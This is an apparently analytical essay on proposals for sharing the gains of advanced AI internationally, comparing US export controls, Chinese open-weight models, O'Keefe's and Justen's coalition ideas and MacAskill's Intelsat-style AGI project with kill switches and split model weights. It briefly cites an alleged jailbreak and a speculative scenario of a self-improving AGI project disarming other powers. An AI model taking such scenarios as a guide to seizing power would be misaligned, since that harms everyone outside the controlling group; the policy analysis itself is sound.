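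The US government has already restricted access at short notice. In 2026 it put export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models and then lifted them. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Bureau considered buyers there more likely than usual to divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet certain reporting requirements, so an American cloud company can bring chips into Indonesia more easily than an Indonesian one can. GPPi names Indonesia and Brazil among the likely targets of the exports programme, so the Commerce Department may promote sales to countries where it has just made them harder.

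The United States could also have stopped Marshall Plan aid, but that would mostly have affected future shipments. If it had cut off France in 1950, the power stations France had already built would have kept running. A hospital that uses an American model on the developer's servers would lose the model as soon as access ended.

American officials reject the idea that countries should avoid this by building everything themselves. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Delhi summit that real sovereignty means owning and using the best technology. The White House says countries that buy American systems can keep sensitive data within their borders, and their own AI companies can become part of the packages. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who promotes Pax Silica, called the push for homegrown AI infrastructure "synchronized mediocrity".

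A poor country that insisted on self-sufficiency could wait years for a worse system. But storing data at home does not ensure that a foreign model keeps running, and assurances from Washington help only as far as buyers believe them. A local copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, would offer better protection because the buyer could run the model without its developer. The exports programme allows models with published weights, known as open-weight models, as long as they don't come from China or another country of concern. A cautious buyer could ask for one, but would still need chips to run it.

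### Chinese models as a rival offer

The Marshall Plan had little competition, because the Soviet Union seems to have taken more from its allies than it gave them. China has much more to offer today. Its companies publish the weights of strong models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and adapt. According to Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official quoted by Axios, China can often supply the infrastructure too, at little or no cost.

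American restrictions make this offer more attractive. Saif Khan, another former Commerce official, expected the controls on Anthropic's models to push much of the world, at least on the margin, from the most capable American models towards Chinese open-weight ones. Washington had mixed results in a similar contest, when it tried to persuade other countries to keep Chinese equipment out of their 5G networks.

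Supporters of an American programme reply that the best American systems are still better than China's, and that cheap Chinese technology carries hidden risks. Weinstein warned that poorer countries could come to rely on Chinese infrastructure that does not work with American systems. Kennedy worried that Chinese standards for surveillance and censorship would be very hard to remove later. Both concerns apply more to data centres and networks than to models. A downloaded model may still reflect Chinese censorship, but China cannot switch it off, and its users can modify or replace it.

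The United States could also compete on the same terms. Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan called for the country to have leading open models. Chatham House saw this as a possible opportunity for countries that want to build on American technology without depending entirely on American companies.

Poorer countries might gain from the rivalry between the United States and China even if they never use a Chinese AI model. Fear of communism led Congress to fund generous grants in 1948, and fear of Chinese influence could lead it to do so again. So far the United States has mostly offered loans, diplomatic help and faster export licences.

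## Offers of AGI benefits in return for cooperation with a US-led project

Some writers want the United States to share the gains from AI in exchange for commitments from other states. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Michel Justen, 2024) cites the Marshall Plan as a precedent for such a trade, because it helped Western Europe recover while giving the United States stronger allies and new markets. The comparison takes up only a few sentences of the essay. Related proposals, some more detailed, draw on other precedents.

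### Paying for commitments

Justen sees two main uses for the offer. The United States could reward states for joining a coalition on safe AI development, whose members would regulate their own developers and stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. It could also use the offer to protect its own lead, since an American project with no close rival could slow down for safety work without being overtaken. A competitor might get AI tools that help mainly with defence if it stopped its riskiest development and didn't steal American models. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, might get money and stronger protection for supplying the American project and supporting tighter export controls.

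The essay sorts the possible benefits into four kinds. They differ a good deal in how easily the United States could take them back.

| Kind of benefit | Examples | Could the United States take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Money and resources | Cash, power grids, access to AI investment funds | Not after delivery, though it could stop future payments |
| Frontier AI | Monitored use of the most capable models, or of slightly older ones | Yes, at any time |
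| National security | Military protection, defences against missiles or bioweapons | It could withdraw protection, but equipment is harder to recover |
| Seats at the table | A say in how developers test models, places on ethics commissions | Yes |

Justen distinguishes sharing these benefits from sharing power, which means giving other countries things that change the balance of power, such as a frontier model's weights, offensive weapons or a veto over how the United States uses its most advanced AI. The boundary is blurry, because even giving money starts to resemble power sharing if the sum is very large and the giver can't take it back.

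Justen doubts that benefits alone would persuade a state to give up its own advanced AI programme. China, for instance, might expect the United States to break the agreement later and keep sole control of a powerful technology, leaving China with little in return for stopping its programme.

By this definition the Marshall Plan was mostly benefit sharing. Recipients got food, fuel and machinery, while the US government kept the final say over who received how much. The plan also required less of recipients. European governments had to raise production and lower trade barriers, which would probably make them richer anyway, whereas a state that stopped training frontier models would give up an industry and perhaps a means of defending itself.

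### Chips for Peace

Justen takes the idea of the coalition from Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), which draws on nuclear agreements. The paper's title echoes "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech on promoting peaceful uses of nuclear energy while limiting the dangers.

Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing the benefits of safe systems, and working together to stop non-members from developing high-risk ones. The United States and its democratic allies could enforce this because they contribute more than 90% of the value of the AI chip supply chain. A country that broke the rules could lose access to chips and data centres.

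Benefit sharing would compensate members for the cost of regulation. Countries could choose from cheaper access to frontier models, help with adapting them, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to lead in working out which offers would attract them, much as Marshall asked the Europeans to draft their own programme.

He also warns that a recipient might take the benefits and then leave. If it kept the chips and model weights, it could use them to build the systems the agreement was supposed to prevent. This is a good reason for the United States to share access that it can withdraw. But such access tends to make the deal riskier for recipients, who worry that they will lose it after they have done their part.

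O'Keefe leaves open whether China should be a member. He thinks the agreement would be much weaker without China if the Chinese succeeded in building their own chip industry.

### A project modelled on a satellite consortium

The most detailed design is in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a Forethought research note by the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill bases the design on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global communications satellite network, rather than on the Marshall Plan. He describes the note as unfinished, does not plan to develop it further, and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

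Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains the appeal of such offers. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964. Members put in capital and received satellite service, technical information and a share of the returns. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5%, but the most important decisions also required some allied support. In return, the United States promised to renegotiate the terms later. It did, and the permanent agreement of 1973 capped its vote at 40%.

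Intelsat is in one respect a better precedent than the Marshall Plan for a bargain over AGI, because it shows the United States keeping a promise that meant giving up control. However, the United States needed ground stations in other countries to run a worldwide network, and it might need partners much less once it had AGI.

MacAskill's proposed project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more AI companies to build AGI. The United States would own 52% of the equity, and the other founders would share 15%. Other countries and companies could buy 23%, though companies would have no vote. The remaining 10% would go to countries "in good standing", including ones that had not joined.

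Votes would be proportional to equity, so the United States could win most decisions by itself. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need the support of at least five of its eight partners for these decisions, and the partners could not make them without the United States. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) defends this arrangement as a way to get most of the benefits of an international project on terms the United States might accept.

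The nine founders would together hold 67% of the equity, just over the two-thirds needed for major decisions, such as amending the treaty or judging which non-members are in good standing. If they agreed, they could make any of these decisions without support from other countries.

### What a country would get for stopping

To stay in good standing, a non-member would have to refrain from attacking members and get permission before training any model with more than a set amount of computation, initially 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations. In return, the country would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, some of the reserved equity, the right to trade in AI-related products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

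Half of the reserved 10% would be split equally between countries, and the other half would be split by population. If 190 countries with a total of 8 billion people qualified and the project were worth $10 trillion, each half would be worth $500 billion. Each country would receive about $2.6 billion, plus $62.50 per person. A country of 230 million people would therefore receive $2.6 billion plus $14.4 billion, or $17 billion. That is 0.17% of the project and about $74 per person.

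| Population | Share of the project | Total value | Value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.027% | $2.7 billion | $2,694 |
| 10 million | 0.033% | $3.3 billion | $326 |
| 230 million | 0.17% | $17 billion | $74 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.90% | $90 billion | $64 |

These figures are the value of a shareholding, not a yearly income. If the project paid out 5% of its value each year, the country of 230 million would receive about $850 million, or less than $4 a person. For a $400 billion economy, that would be 0.2% of GDP, compared with the 2.3% a year that Italy received from the Marshall Plan. The project could be worth far more than $10 trillion. If AGI did most of the world's paid work, a valuation of $100 trillion might be too low, and every figure in the table would be at least ten times larger.

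Most countries would have little reason to refuse, because they can't train frontier models. China would give up much more. As a non-member, it would get about $90 billion in equity but no vote, and it would have to leave the most powerful technology to a group led by its main rival. It could join and buy shares, but even if it bought the whole 23% on offer, it could not block a decision that all the founders supported. MacAskill would invite China to join, and he keeps Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make China more likely to accept. But Marshall also invited the Soviet Union, on terms it was unlikely to accept. The Soviet Union refused, and China could well do the same.

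Poorer countries could accept the deal and still end up dependent on the United States. Tech Policy Press's *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* warns that strategic sharing may reinforce American dominance without giving these countries more autonomy or bargaining power. MacAskill concedes that his founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks the US government may not accept anything broader. His plan would at least give them a stake in the profits, which neither the American exports programme nor the UN's proposed fund offers.

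### Why other states might not believe the offer

A bargain like this needs a credible commitment, a promise that others have reason to believe will be kept even when breaking it becomes tempting. The Marshall Plan hardly needed one, because if the aid had stopped, recipients could have kept the goods they had received and dropped any reforms they disliked. Under an AGI agreement, a country might have to stop its own research years before most of the benefits arrived, and the United States could cut off its access to models overnight.

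The US government can quickly cut off foreign access to AI models, as it did in June 2026. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic shut the models off for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access, while some early testers, including Cisco, kept a preview version (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

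Access remained uncertain afterwards. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* pointed out in July that the department could withdraw it again. The European Union had just joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition. Its negotiator mainly asked for a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but he went home without even an informal one (Reiners, *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, 2026). In September the White House asked to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). In October the administration still hadn't published its framework for frontier models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that it was unclear whether the framework prevented companies from sharing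 models with foreign governments.

Reiners thinks Europeans have overreacted. He describes the June order as a hurried response to an alleged jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) and says Washington has less self-destructive ways to coerce its allies. It also had not promised them access, so it did not break its word. But a cybersecurity agency that loses a model is no better off because the order was hasty. Washington's refusal to give the EU a guarantee is arguably stronger evidence, because the EU had asked for a fairly modest promise.

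AGI could make the problem much worse. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government if its systems rapidly improved themselves. It might automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm every other power. The note calls these possibilities speculative, but a state that could do even some of these things could break an agreement with almost no consequences. Justen accepts that treaties, sanctions and the value of a reputation for honesty might all then fail to hold the state to its promises, and leaves the problem unsolved.

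The United States was far stronger than its partners in 1948 and still delivered the aid, partly because it wanted a prosperous Europe as a trading partner and a barrier to Soviet influence. With AGI, it might have no serious rival and little need for foreign workers or customers. Whether it shared the benefits would then depend more on goodwill than Marshall Plan aid did.

### Who owns the gains, and who gets paid

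The US government may also have fewer benefits to give than these proposals assume. Justen acknowledges that AI companies could keep most of the gains, leaving the government mainly with higher tax revenue. MacAskill avoids this problem by having the international project own the models and hire companies to build them. But governments would first have to create and finance that project, and he expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

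A simpler approach would be for Congress to buy AI services for other countries. Under the Marshall Plan, the US government did not own the tractor factories, so it paid manufacturers to supply Europe. The AI purchases would still depend on Congress continuing to fund them.

The US government has become much more involved in deciding who can use frontier AI models. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models*, reported in July that the administration was dictating which companies could use new systems from Anthropic and OpenAI. The administration was also deciding which NATO allies could use the models most capable of cyber operations, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the power to withhold a company's product does not give the government a claim on the company's profits or let it promise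 foreigners a low price.

A generous offer meant to slow the AI race could instead speed it up. Justen worries that states would expand their AI programmes to gain bargaining power if they expected the United States to pay them to stop. MacAskill's formula largely avoids this for non-members, because their equity depends on their population rather than on what they could build. But this also means that a country with an advanced programme gets no extra payment for giving it up.

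Bargaining over membership could still reward states that are able to make threats. MacAskill suggests that allies might press the United States by withholding chipmaking equipment or starting an "Airbus for AGI", a joint rival like the one Europeans built to compete with Boeing. They would be wise to bargain early, while the United States still needed their equipment and engineers.

### Ways to make the promise more credible

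Justen suggests dividing an agreement into small, reversible steps. China could stop some frontier work without dismantling its programme, and start again if the United States broke the agreement. This would work reasonably well as long as China could catch up, but if the United States built AGI during the halt, restarting might help China very little.

Justen also suggests escrow, while calling the idea speculative. Each side would deposit something valuable with a neutral party and lose it by breaking the agreement. The deposit would have to be worth more than the gains from cheating, which is hard to arrange if those gains include military dominance. A dominant state might also take its deposit back.

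MacAskill relies more on physical control. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres. If the Americans tried to seize the project, an ally could stop it. MacAskill admits that Washington might not tolerate this, and mentions a milder version in which each founder could destroy only its own share of the chips. Under either version, the United States could try to disable the switches on its own soil before announcing anything. Its allies might also hesitate to destroy something worth trillions of dollars over a serious but ambiguous violation.

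The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, if this proves technically feasible. At least six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. This would make a stored model harder to steal. However, the project would generally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controlled the machines it ran on might be able to copy them. Read literally, the rule would also let six allies decrypt the model without American consent, which the US government would be unlikely to accept.

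Kill switches and split weights would protect only the founding members. A non-member would hold shares and a written promise, but the founders could later vote to change the treaty. *AGI and World Government* recommends credible assurances for outsiders, because frightened states might steal weights, cut corners on safety or attack data centres. It does not explain what would make them credible. Paying outsiders partly in advance, with money or power stations, would help, but the United States would then risk outsiders keeping the payment and resuming training.
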